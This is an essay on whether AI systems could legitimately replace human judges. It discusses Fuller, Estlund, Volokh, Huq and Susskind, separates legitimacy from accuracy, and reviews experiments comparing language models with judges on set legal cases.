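# Must a Judge Be Human? Legitimacy, Relation and Human Capacity in the Objection to AI Decision-Making

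## What the objection to AI judges claims

An AI judge is an artificial intelligence system that makes the binding decision in a legal case in place of a human. Courts so far use AI mostly to help judges, but lawyers and philosophers already argue about replacing them. Much of that argument concerns mistakes, such as invented citations, misread evidence and bias, which can become rarer. Many people would still object to an AI judge that decided more accurately than the humans it replaced, but it is much less clear what they would be objecting to.

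*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, in Scottish Legal News, summarises an article that Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote for *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. Sumption welcomes the use of AI to work through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case, but he calls judging itself "an inherently human business". He argues that a machine cannot empathise with people's aspirations and failings, and that a judge's "moral and emotional response" is part of the work. He also predicts that losing parties will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human.

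Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), published on a media-law blog in November, makes the opposite case. The byline credits Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, "as told to" Zoe McCallum, who practises media and public law at Matrix, a London barristers' chambers. The text is an edited speech in favour of the motion at a conference debate, with a closing note that the views are not necessarily "either author's own". Much of it argues through jokes. For example, McCallum answers the objection that AI systems hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods fluently, by saying that juries do too and that lawyers call the result the verdict.

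The speech makes four serious claims among its jokes. A model that has taken in every reported case could decide more consistently. It might come to assess witnesses better than a judge who watches their faces, a method McCallum ranks with reading tea leaves. Researchers may learn to trace how a machine reached its answer, whereas judges often construct their reasons afterwards. A machine is also fast, which matters when the Crown Court in England and Wales has a backlog of 80,000 cases. The footnotes are more cautious than the speech. They cite two papers that dispute the well-known study in which parole boards grew more lenient after lunch. According to the speech, AI reasoning has doubled "roughly every four months since 2019", but the footnote gives seven months for that whole period and four only for 2024 to 2026. Those figures are for the length of task a system can complete, not for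 reasoning itself.

The speech is an incomplete reply to Sumption. The advantages McCallum describes are decisions that are more consistent, quicker or easier to check, so the speech belongs with the better-decision argument, on which people have a claim to the better decision whether a human or a machine makes it. McCallum does not discuss who may decide, what a judge owes to the person in the dock, or mercy. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, noticed a similar gap a day later. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) grants most of the case but finds that judgment by a machine still doesn't feel right, and he asks why that feeling isn't just one more human bias.

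### What adjudication is

Whether a machine can do a judge's job depends on what the job is. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave an influential answer in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He described adjudication as a way of deciding in which an institution guarantees the people affected the chance to take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Voters take part in an election by voting, and although they may also campaign and argue, nobody has to listen. A judge has to listen to the parties, so sleeping through counsel's argument is wrong in a way that sleeping through a political broadcast is not for a voter.

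Fuller argued that an account of adjudication should start from the parties' participation, and that the need for an impartial judge follows from it. He rejected starting from the office of judge. A judge at a livestock fair is impartial and may even be a government official, but does not adjudicate, because hearing the farmers' arguments is not part of the job. The same is true of a baseball umpire.

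The demand for rationality also follows from the parties' participation. A farmer who trades surplus potatoes for onions need only say that the trade suited both sides. It would be odd to ask him to defend it "on general grounds", but people do ask that of a court. If the parties can take part only by giving reasons, their participation is a farce when the decision is not even meant to be reasonable. Fuller used the same standard to find the limits of adjudication. When a collector leaves a mixed lot of paintings to two museums in equal shares, where each painting should go depends on where the others go, so neither side has a clear issue to argue. The task is unsuitable for adjudication, whoever the judge is, because the parties cannot participate properly.

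Very little in this account requires a human judge. Fuller borrows the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that accusing presupposes "a person before whom the accusation is presented", but no step of the argument depends on the word "person". The account does require a decision-maker that attends to the arguments. A machine that processed all the submissions but would have reached the same result without them fails this condition, and so does a human judge who decided before the hearing. A machine whose decisions varied with the merits of the arguments would meet at least the outward part of the condition. Whether there is also an inward part is disputed. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) holds that there is, drawing on Fuller's other work, on the internal morality of law, to argue that legal order presupposes an official who understands law as a purposive enterprise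 and can take criticism for failing it.

### Legitimacy, accuracy and justice

A tenant, for example, faces eviction over three months' unpaid rent. She says the boiler failed, she paid for the repair, and the landlord agreed by text message to let her deduct the cost. The landlord says he agreed to only one month's deduction. The judge misreads the messages and orders her out. A passer-by in the public gallery reads them correctly and concludes that she may stay.

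A judge's order against a tenant is binding even if she decided the case wrongly. The tenant can appeal, but bailiffs may act on the order until an appeal succeeds. If a passer-by reaches the right answer, nobody has to act on it. The judge has legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, which the passer-by lacks. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His example is the jury. After a proper trial, a jailer must not free a convict he privately believes innocent, and a vigilante must not punish someone the jury acquitted, even if the jury got it wrong.

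Accuracy still matters to legitimacy. Estlund adds that a single verdict can bind without being true, but the procedure must have some tendency to find the truth, because a trial that convicted at random would bind nobody. Joseph Raz's theory ties accuracy and legitimacy more closely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains it, one person normally has authority over another if the other will comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgment. An accurate enough AI might earn authority that way, though Estlund denies that expertise alone can confer it.

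Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that those who rule them are entitled to rule, which is what the sociologist Max Weber meant by "legitimacy". A survey can measure such beliefs, but they can be false. For example, a tenant might trust an impostor in a robe or distrust a properly appointed judge. Sumption's prediction about how people will take adverse decisions concerns perceived legitimacy, so it could be entirely correct without showing that a machine lacks the right to decide. Briggs (2026), in a speech published by the UK Supreme Court, makes a similar distinction between what he calls "the democratic question" about judges' use of AI and the question of how useful AI is.

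Justice differs from all of these. Suppose a statute required eviction whenever rent was three months late, whatever the reason, and a tenant had fallen behind while in hospital. A judge who ordered her eviction would apply the law accurately and with full authority, but many people would call the result unjust. Political philosophers draw the same distinction for states. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that a state can also be just but illegitimate, since it might impose a just order in an inappropriate way.

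### Replacing a judge and assisting one

Sumption accepts AI that assists judges but objects to AI that replaces them, and most judges who have spoken on the subject take a similar view. The line between the two is harder to draw than it sounds, because someone can write the first draft of a decision without being the person who makes it. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls a South African arbitration of 1999 in which he was the arbitrator's assistant and wrote the first draft of the award. The losing company learned this from the fee note and argued in court that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, and Milo had drafted from the arbitrator's own views, under his direction, before the arbitrator reworked the text.

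A machine can now take the assistant's place. Given a case file, a current language model splits the text into short fragments called tokens, turns them into numbers and computes a reply one token at a time, often after writing out long intermediate working. The reply can list the issues, weigh each side's evidence, apply the law and take the form of a reasoned judgment. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, thinks these models "do not reason as lawyers or judges reason".

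Several existing or proposed systems come close to the line without crossing it:

- In the construction cases that the American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator" handles, according to Meliniotis, the parties confirm the system's summary of their submissions, and the system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it.
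- Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* proposes a system for pre-trial disputes over evidence that would receive the same papers as the judge and produce a reasoned proposed ruling.
- In the Netherlands, as Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, report, a pilot uses language models to help judges write verdicts in criminal cases.

In one small area, the English courts have gone further. When a defendant in the online money-claims service admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm orders the instalments, and a judge looks at the case only if a party asks for reconsideration.

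*AI Jurisprudence* sorts such arrangements into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. The middle category is awkward because, as Meliniotis describes, a decision-maker who relies on machine summaries and drafts can slide from author to editor and finally to publisher while a human name stays on the judgment. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act lets AI support judicial decisions but requires a human to make the final decision, and courts have begun to rule on how much a judge may delegate. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that the head of civil justice in England and Wales takes a similar position and wants an early answer on when people may consent to a machine's decision. The objection is easiest to examine when the AI hears the tenant's case and makes the order itself, with no human signing it.

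### Two tests and four kinds of objection

People who object to that arrangement often give several reasons at once. Two suppositions help to pull them apart. Neither is a forecast.

Under the equal-accuracy test, we suppose that the AI decides at least as accurately as the human judge would. If an objection then disappears, it was about accuracy. Under the equal-capacity test, we also suppose that some non-human being, a machine or a visitor from another planet, has every capacity that anyone claims for human judges. It gives its real reasons, can answer for them, and feels for the people in front of it. If an objection disappears only at this stage, it was about a capacity. Any remaining objection rests either on the judge's authority or relation to the parties, or on humanity as such. The passer-by in the gallery helps to distinguish the two, because an objection from authority applies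 to him as well, while an objection from humanity as such cannot apply to any human.

| What the tenant might say about the AI judge | Supposing equal accuracy | Supposing equal capacities too | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It misread the text messages." | Disappears | Disappears | Accuracy |
| "It has no idea what losing a home means." | Remains | Disappears | Capacity |
| "Nobody gave it the right to put me out." | Remains | Remains, and applies to the passer-by | Relation or authority |
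| "A human being should decide this." | Remains | Remains, and applies to no human | Humanity as such |

Relation and authority share a row because both concern how the judge stands towards the parties. The tenant might complain that the AI could never come before a court on the same terms as she does. She could make the same complaint about a king whom no court may try.

Applying the tests to real objections can change how we classify them. Downes answers his own question by saying that people sense countless variables behind one another's conduct, which they cannot name and which today's far simpler machines miss. If sensing them leads to better decisions, this is an objection about accuracy, and it no longer applies once we assume the AI is equally accurate. Paar (2026), in a New York University law journal, argues that AI lacks the core capabilities of judging, including the social skills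 for finding facts and the ability to justify a decision. The social skills seem to matter because they make decisions more accurate. Justification might matter for other reasons too, since the tenant may want reasons even when the order is right.

Sumption's remarks on empathy are ambiguous in the same way. He may mean that empathy can help a judge understand a witness better and so make fewer errors, or that the tenant should receive empathy whatever the result. Empathy has process value only on the second reading, meaning value in how a decision is reached, beyond the quality of the outcome. Metikoš and van Domselaar find the same division in theories of why litigants should be able to contest a decision. Some writers value contestation because it corrects errors, and others because it respects the litigant's dignity even if it changes nothing.

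Meliniotis holds that systems will eventually be more accurate than many human decision-makers, so an objection based on malfunction will be short-lived. Meliniotis welcomes empathy and wisdom in a judge but does not require them. Legitimate adjudication does, however, require a responsible human author who can own the decision and answer for it. Applying the equal-capacity test raises the question of whether that author must be human. Meliniotis distinguishes human minds by their capacity to occupy an office, understand themselves as bound by norms, take criticism and change their conduct. If a non-human being could do all of that, the argument would give no reason to bar it from judging. The same question arises for *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"). The article finds an implicit right to a human judge in the fair-trial guarantees of two human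 rights treaties, and its grounds include reasoned judgment and empathy, which are also capacities.

The objection that AI lacks consciousness could mean that a judge must be conscious or that a judge must be human. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports the worry of an Australian chief justice, Peter Quinlan, who had used AI to turn a favourite poem into lyrics in the style of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. Quinlan thought that qualia, the felt quality of experience, were missing, and that their absence could make law "inhuman". If any conscious being would do, his objection concerns a capacity that machines may or may not come to have. If the experience has to be that of a human life, no machine could ever qualify, and neither could the visitor from another planet, however well it understood the tenant and even if parliament had appointed it and made it subject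 to the same laws as she is. Sumption's phrase "inherently human" suggests that stronger position, but his reason, that a judge's work "can never be impersonal", does not establish it, because the visitor need not be impersonal either.

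## The argument that people are owed only the better decision

Someone who accepts the better-decision argument would appoint the visitor from another planet if it decided cases better than the available humans do, and would treat a machine the same way. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026), who named the argument and thinks it fails, describes the usual strategy for defending it. A defender takes a value that people cite in favour of human judges, such as dignity or freedom from bias, and replies that the value only calls for a decision with certain qualities. Whether a machine can produce such a decision is then a technical question.

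Applied to courts, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Litigants have a claim to correct decisions that arrive without ruinous cost or delay.
2. A judge's human qualities, such as experience, integrity and sympathy, matter because they help to produce such decisions.
3. If a machine produces them at least as reliably, those qualities give no reason to prefer the human.
4. Where the machine falls short, the remedy is to improve it, or to use a human for as long as the human does better.

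Nearly all the weight rests on the claim that a judge's human qualities matter only for what they produce.

### Volokh's blind test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed a test of whether a machine is good enough for a job. He named it after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average humans carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. For judges, the results are written opinions, and the panel might consist of retired judges. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human in the pool it would join. A program meant for the Supreme Court would therefore have to meet a higher standard than one meant for a state trial court.

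Panellists mark each opinion by whether it persuades them. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the measure because experts disagree about what is correct, fair or wise, and in a hard case a single expert may find several answers defensible. A panellist persuaded by an opinion has thereby concluded that its result is right. A program could choose its decisions by the same measure. It would draft the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each draft was, and issue the most persuasive one.

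Findings of fact need a different test, since a panel of lawyers cannot tell from a well-written opinion whether a witness lied. Volokh would show the program and several experienced judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and compare how often each reaches the right finding.

On Volokh's test, how the program works doesn't affect its score. He imagines a Judge Hal, which applies rules of law that its programmers wrote into it, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the rules, Robby should get the job, even though Hal is the one following rules. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes this as the difference between complying with a rule, which involves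 taking guidance from it, and merely conforming to it. Volokh requires only conformity. He regards a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as "means to an end", and he treats compassion similarly. Panellists who want compassion can give marks for it, but only as it appears in the judgments.

Volokh would introduce AI judges by something like promotion. A program would first draft opinions for human judges, then start deciding cases once judges found they almost never needed to revise its drafts. Businesses could try AI judging earlier by agreeing to AI arbitration. He thinks American courts would need constitutional amendments before they could use AI judges, and he worries a good deal about hackers.

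The test cannot detect a process value, because the panellists only read opinions. If the tenant with the broken boiler had half an hour to explain herself to somebody who listened, that would not affect the score unless it changed the written judgment. Volokh acknowledges this omission in a footnote, where he calls his approach a form of utilitarianism because he asks which kind of judging gives the results people want, not which kind best fits a theory of how judges ought to behave. He adds that the panel can consist entirely of Kantians, but they would still be assessing results. (Whether an opinion written to persuade must also give the real reasons for the decision is a further dispute.) He also concedes that if the public refuses to accept AI judges, even irrationally, that may be reason enough to reject them.

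### Health without doctors

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, defends the same attitude, which he calls "outcome-thinking". In a 2019 book on online courts, which Tasioulas quotes, Susskind describes an "AI fallacy", the assumption that a machine can do human work only by copying how humans do it. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Why Some People Get AI Wrong* (2025) summarises a chapter of a later book in which Susskind says that Henry Kissinger admired AI because he looked at its results, while Noam Chomsky dismissed it because he looked at how it worked. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, Susskind says that people want health rather than doctors, and that professionals tend to confuse how they deliver an outcome with the value of the outcome.

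This is a fair warning to lawyers, who have spent years perfecting their methods and have an income to protect. It also has some urgency. Tasioulas cites an estimate from Susskind's earlier book that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, along with backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Susskind argues that an AI decision is far better than nothing for a person who will never get to court. But that does not help much with the tenant, who already has a judge. Susskind himself thinks it is unfruitful to ask whether AI will replace judges and would rather ask whether states or markets will offer new ways of resolving disputes. In a 2020 lecture, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts*, he foresaw automated decisions at the front of the justice system but kept judges for the cases that really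 need them.

The comparison with medicine gives this argument only limited support. In a conversation with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the American legal scholar Tim Wu accepts the argument for diagnosis, where a patient has little reason to insist on a human if a machine reads a scan more accurately. But he denies that law has a comparable measure of success, because legitimacy and fair procedure are part of what makes a result just. Even in medicine, outcomes may not be all that matters. Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and prescribes without listening or explaining. The other treats free people, and questions, teaches and persuades them before prescribing. Plato's characters think the second doctor far better. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that he probably cures more people, since he learns from his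 patients and keeps them cooperative. To find out whether his way of treating patients also matters in itself, one would have to ask whether a free patient would still have a complaint about the slaves' doctor if both doctors had the same record of cures.

### Huq's search for a right to a human decision

European law contains something like a right to a human decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people may object to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq looked for a principle that would justify such a right and found none.

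Huq begins by doubting that any decision is purely a machine's. People choose the type of model, select and label the data it learns from, decide what it should predict, and adjust it when they are dissatisfied with the results. Every system therefore has some human involvement before it handles its first case. Objectors want a human to act at a particular moment, after the machine has dealt with the individual, and Huq asks why the timing should matter so much.

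He argues that it does not matter for accuracy, because machines generally make fewer mistakes than humans on tasks that both can do. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence in which a model's forecasts could have cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. A machine's errors may fall unfairly on one group, but a human's errors may too.

Dignity seems a more promising reason to want a human judge. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that taking away the opportunity denies their self-worth. Huq replies that a hearing before a human can itself be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to listen while a powerful stranger goes through her failings in public, in a hurry and perhaps with open dislike, which a machine would not feel. Huq adds that the wish for a human may be a habit the next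 generation will not share, and that for now it might seem "little more than an aesthetic preference". This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human judges always respect people, but it does not settle the case of a judge who does respect the claimant, which is presumably the case defenders of dignity have in mind.

The strongest case against him seems to be that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a claim to housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq answers that we should look at the whole system rather than one sympathetic applicant. If everyone the machine refused could appeal to a human, some people like Taylor would succeed, but so would some people the machine had rightly refused. People with money and education would also be more likely to appeal.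 He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions worse, and concludes that correcting the records and the tool is the better remedy.

His answer works better against a human who checks a machine than against a human who tries a case, because a trial gives both sides the chance to expose false claims. But Taylor's story shows only that she needed someone, or something, to take notice when she said the record was wrong, not that she needed a human judge.

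Perhaps the state owes people reasons for its decisions. Huq points out that officials often give none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that even Fuller did not think adjudication always requires a court to state its reasons. He adds that a machine's designers did their reasoning earlier, when they chose its criteria. This point is much less convincing for a trial, because a designer's reasons for choosing a criterion cannot explain why the court read the landlord's text message to the tenant as it did.

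A related complaint is that machines judge people by statistics. Huq explains the worry with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she can see it. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. If courts punished people on statistical evidence like the owner's, the threat of punishment would not deter anyone, because people's conduct would not affect whether they were punished. Huq allows that this could count against some machine decisions about past conduct. But a machine can also receive individual evidence, and he thinks deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's.

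The remaining concern is the effect on society at large. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, fear that AI adjudication will make the legal system more incomprehensible and alienating. Huq takes seriously the danger that machines will give more power to already powerful governments and companies, but he doubts that individuals could counter this by separately demanding a human decision-maker. He thinks audits or breaking up concentrations of power would do more.

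He ends by proposing a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not learn from flawed data, and it must meet its industry's standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues more broadly for a right to the better decision, whatever its source. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right, and mentions that eBay customers are more likely to return after using its automated dispute service than if they had never had a dispute. But customers who accept software's decisions about their purchases have not agreed to let it decide whether someone goes to prison.

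Huq's conclusion covers less of the courts' work than his title might suggest. He writes about decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and he excludes many matters that go to trial. He also says that machines should not make morally charged judgments, and grants that many of the questions courts decide have a moral element. Whether a tenant behaved reasonably is one of them. Cox doubts that this exception holds for language models that can imitate moral reasoning. Huq presents it as a technical limit, which would hold only until machines improved. But if humans should make moral judgments as a matter of principle, that is a ground for a right to a human decision after all, and it would apply to much of what courts do.

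### The luck of the draw

Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, gives a reason to expect machines to do better. Human judges can be biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction, but they are also noisy, meaning that their decisions vary when they should not. Tasioulas describes the three kinds of noise identified in *Noise* (2021), Sunstein's book with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. The same judge may decide differently after a weekend when his football team lost. Some judges are generally harsher than others. Two judges who are equally severe on average may be severe about different cases.

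The book cites a study of US asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If their caseloads were alike and every case had one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 83%, whatever the right answers were, so at least one judge was wrong in more than two cases out of five. Differences between judges in sentencing are less extreme. Huq cites an estimate that they doubled after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could serve six months longer.

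A program that always gives the same answer to the same file would end this lottery. It would also be easier to check for prejudice. As Volokh points out, testers can give a program the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, which they cannot do with a human judge who remembers the first hearing. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a program that refused every asylum seeker would have no noise at all. But noise is objectionable apart from the errors it causes. Even if the refusal was correct, an applicant refused by the stricter judge can complain that the judge next door would have let her in. Her complaint is about how the system treats people, so here a process value favours the machine.

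### What a human process would have to be worth

The better-decision argument succeeds only if a human process has no value of its own, or if better outcomes outweigh that value. A simple sum makes the second possibility precise. Let L be the harm that a wrong decision does, let p(AI) and p(human) be the probabilities that each decides correctly, and let V be the value that a human process adds to each case. The human is preferable only if

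V > L × (p(AI) − p(human)).

Suppose that the AI is right 95% of the time, the human is right 90% of the time, and L is 100. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors and the human makes 100. The 50 extra errors do 5,000 units of harm, so the human process must be worth more than 5 units per case to justify them. Since the human makes one extra error in every twenty cases, anyone who prefers the human must believe that twenty human hearings are together worth more than avoiding one wrongful eviction. Some people might well believe that, but all twenty tenants benefit from a human hearing, while only one loses her home because of the extra error.

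The figures are invented, not taken from experiments on AI deciding cases, and the sum assumes that we know which decisions count as errors, which Cox disputes. It still shows what each side has to claim. When the two are equally accurate, the right-hand side is zero and any positive V favours the human. A defender of the machine must then argue that V is zero or negative, or point to the cost of a human hearing. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's observation that every procedural safeguard uses limited resources and that at some point the expense exceeds the benefit. If a human hearing costs 3 units more than a machine's, V must exceed 8 in the example to favour the human, or 3 if the two are equally accurate.

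V is also easy to overestimate. If a court decided the tenant's case correctly without letting her speak, most people would think it had wronged her, which is good evidence that process has some value. But an AI judge could also let her speak, so being heard counts toward V only to the extent that a machine cannot provide it. A humiliating hearing of the kind Huq describes would make V negative.

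A graver case strengthens the argument for the machine only if V stays the same while L grows. L is larger when an error means years in prison, but a defendant who faces prison may also care much more about who judges him than a driver disputing a parking fine does. If V grows in proportion to L, the seriousness of the case makes no difference, and the choice in the example depends only on whether a human process is worth more than 5% of the harm of an error.

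A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose that the human's 100 errors are 10 wrongful convictions and 90 wrongful acquittals, while the AI's 50 errors are 30 wrongful convictions and 20 wrongful acquittals. If a wrongful conviction does 100 units of harm and a wrongful acquittal does 10, the human's errors do 1,900 units of harm and the AI's do 3,200. The human is then the better judge on outcomes alone, despite being less accurate.

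### A right that does not enter the sum

Some objectors would refuse to put a number on V. They might say that the tenant has a right to a human judge, and that a court may not take it away just because the totals are better without it. American law recognises at least one procedural right of roughly this kind. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that a criminal defendant may conduct his own defence, and that a court may not force a lawyer on him merely because a lawyer would make the verdict more reliable. Huq reads the case law as protecting a defendant's choice of who acts for him, not personal participation for its own sake. Even on that reading, the right does not depend on whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

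If the tenant's right to a human judge were like that, a gap of five percentage points would not override it, though a much larger gap could. Few people would insist on a human judge if humans were right half the time and machines almost always, because that would mean hundreds of avoidable injustices in every thousand cases.

Such a right would also need a justification, and neither Volokh nor Huq shows that none is possible. Volokh sets aside theories of how judges ought to behave. Huq discusses a claim by the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan that the law's moral authority over citizens depends on their taking part in its decisions as responsible equals. He does not find it compelling, but he admits in a footnote that he has no complete response, because he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. Like Fuller's account of participation, Allan's claim would not by itself rule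 out an AI judge, because an objector would still have to show that people who present a case to a machine are not taking part as equals.

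## What accuracy means when the law is uncertain

Researchers have begun to give language models the same case files as real judges, so measured error rates can start to replace invented ones. But to measure accuracy, they must first determine which decisions are correct, and they have done that in very different ways.

### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The one legal question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes, or only that he knew of them and helped substantially. The judges received the agreed facts, both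 sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and had an hour to decide.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read a precedent that made specific direction unnecessary, which pointed towards upholding the conviction, and the others read one that required specific direction, which pointed towards overturning the conviction. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn regarded the difference between the defendants as legally irrelevant. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

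Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it to process whole, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The differences they report between the groups give these rates of upholding the conviction:

| | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for overturning | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
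|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 runs) | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Judges (31) | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students (91) | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |

GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent and not, to any significant degree, on the defendant's character, while the judges' decisions showed the opposite pattern. They differed most when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Horvat. In those cases GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but the judges did so only 40% of the time. The judges were also more likely to uphold when the precedent favoured overturning than when it favoured upholding, which is hard to explain under any theory of judging and may be due to the small sample.

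The experiment had no strictly correct decision, because the precedent was persuasive but not binding and a judge could lawfully reject it. The experiment measured how far each group responded to something legally relevant and to something supposedly irrelevant, though whether sympathy should sway a judge is disputed. Posner and Saran call the model and the students formalists, because they follow the legal materials, and the judges realists, because they sometimes depart from those materials for moral or practical reasons. Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard shows who judged better.

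They still lean towards thinking the model worse because it decided like law students, whom nobody would put on the bench. This inference seems weak. Students lack many things that a judge needs, such as experience of running a trial, but they may still be good at applying a precedent they have just read. And if the judges' departures from precedent reflected professional wisdom, we would not expect them to uphold more convictions when the precedent went the other way.

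The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a machine would end the lottery between judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the decisions changed. They also repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. In 12 of these, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the models differed from one another. Some favoured the sympathetic defendant, and in one configuration GPT-4.1 tended to decide contrary to the precedent.

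### An accident in Kansas

A second experiment used a case with a correct answer. Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a much more ordinary case, in which a woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

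Some judges had to imagine they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, so the two approaches always gave opposite answers. The researchers also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

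Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran the eight versions 25 times each on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, which gave the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, close to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, and GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, whatever the local law required.

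But the 52% is unfair to the judges. If we weight each version equally, they reached the designated answer 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% of the time under South Dakota's standard. That standard requires courts to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. Posner and Saran doubt that it yields only one right answer. They quote a judge who chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and thought the shared home "trivial" by comparison. That looks like a defensible legal judgment, although it counts as an error under the answer key.

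Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for argument, so the model's 100% against the judges' 77% is better evidence of an advantage. Even so, only about eight judges decided each version, and they had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

Some of the judges may have been avoiding the cap on purpose. Only 31% applied Kansas law, though the answer key required 46% to do so, and the shortfall was larger under South Dakota's loose standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points). Perhaps they thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages, and used what freedom the law gave them. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for undermining the constitutional right to a jury trial. The judges still had to apply the law as it stood, so the later ruling doesn't make them right. But courts sometimes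 change the law, and a decision-maker that scores 100% against today's answer key may not help anyone see that the key needs revising. Posner and Saran end by asking whether the newer models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

In both experiments, the judges and the models were given settled facts. They didn't have to decide whom to believe, which is most of the work in a case like that of the tenant who says her boiler failed. So on this evidence, AI already meets the accuracy condition for one part of judging, applying a clear rule to settled facts.

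### Other ways to count a decision as correct

Much of the law requires people to be reasonable without giving a number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 language models to estimate 25 such quantities, including how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many minutes a traffic stop should take. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times.

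The models' answers were judged against the spread of human answers, because no answer counted as correct. Most fell within that spread, but they clustered more tightly than the human answers, and occasionally a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers were also more favourable to governments and companies, and closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues say these findings need confirmation.

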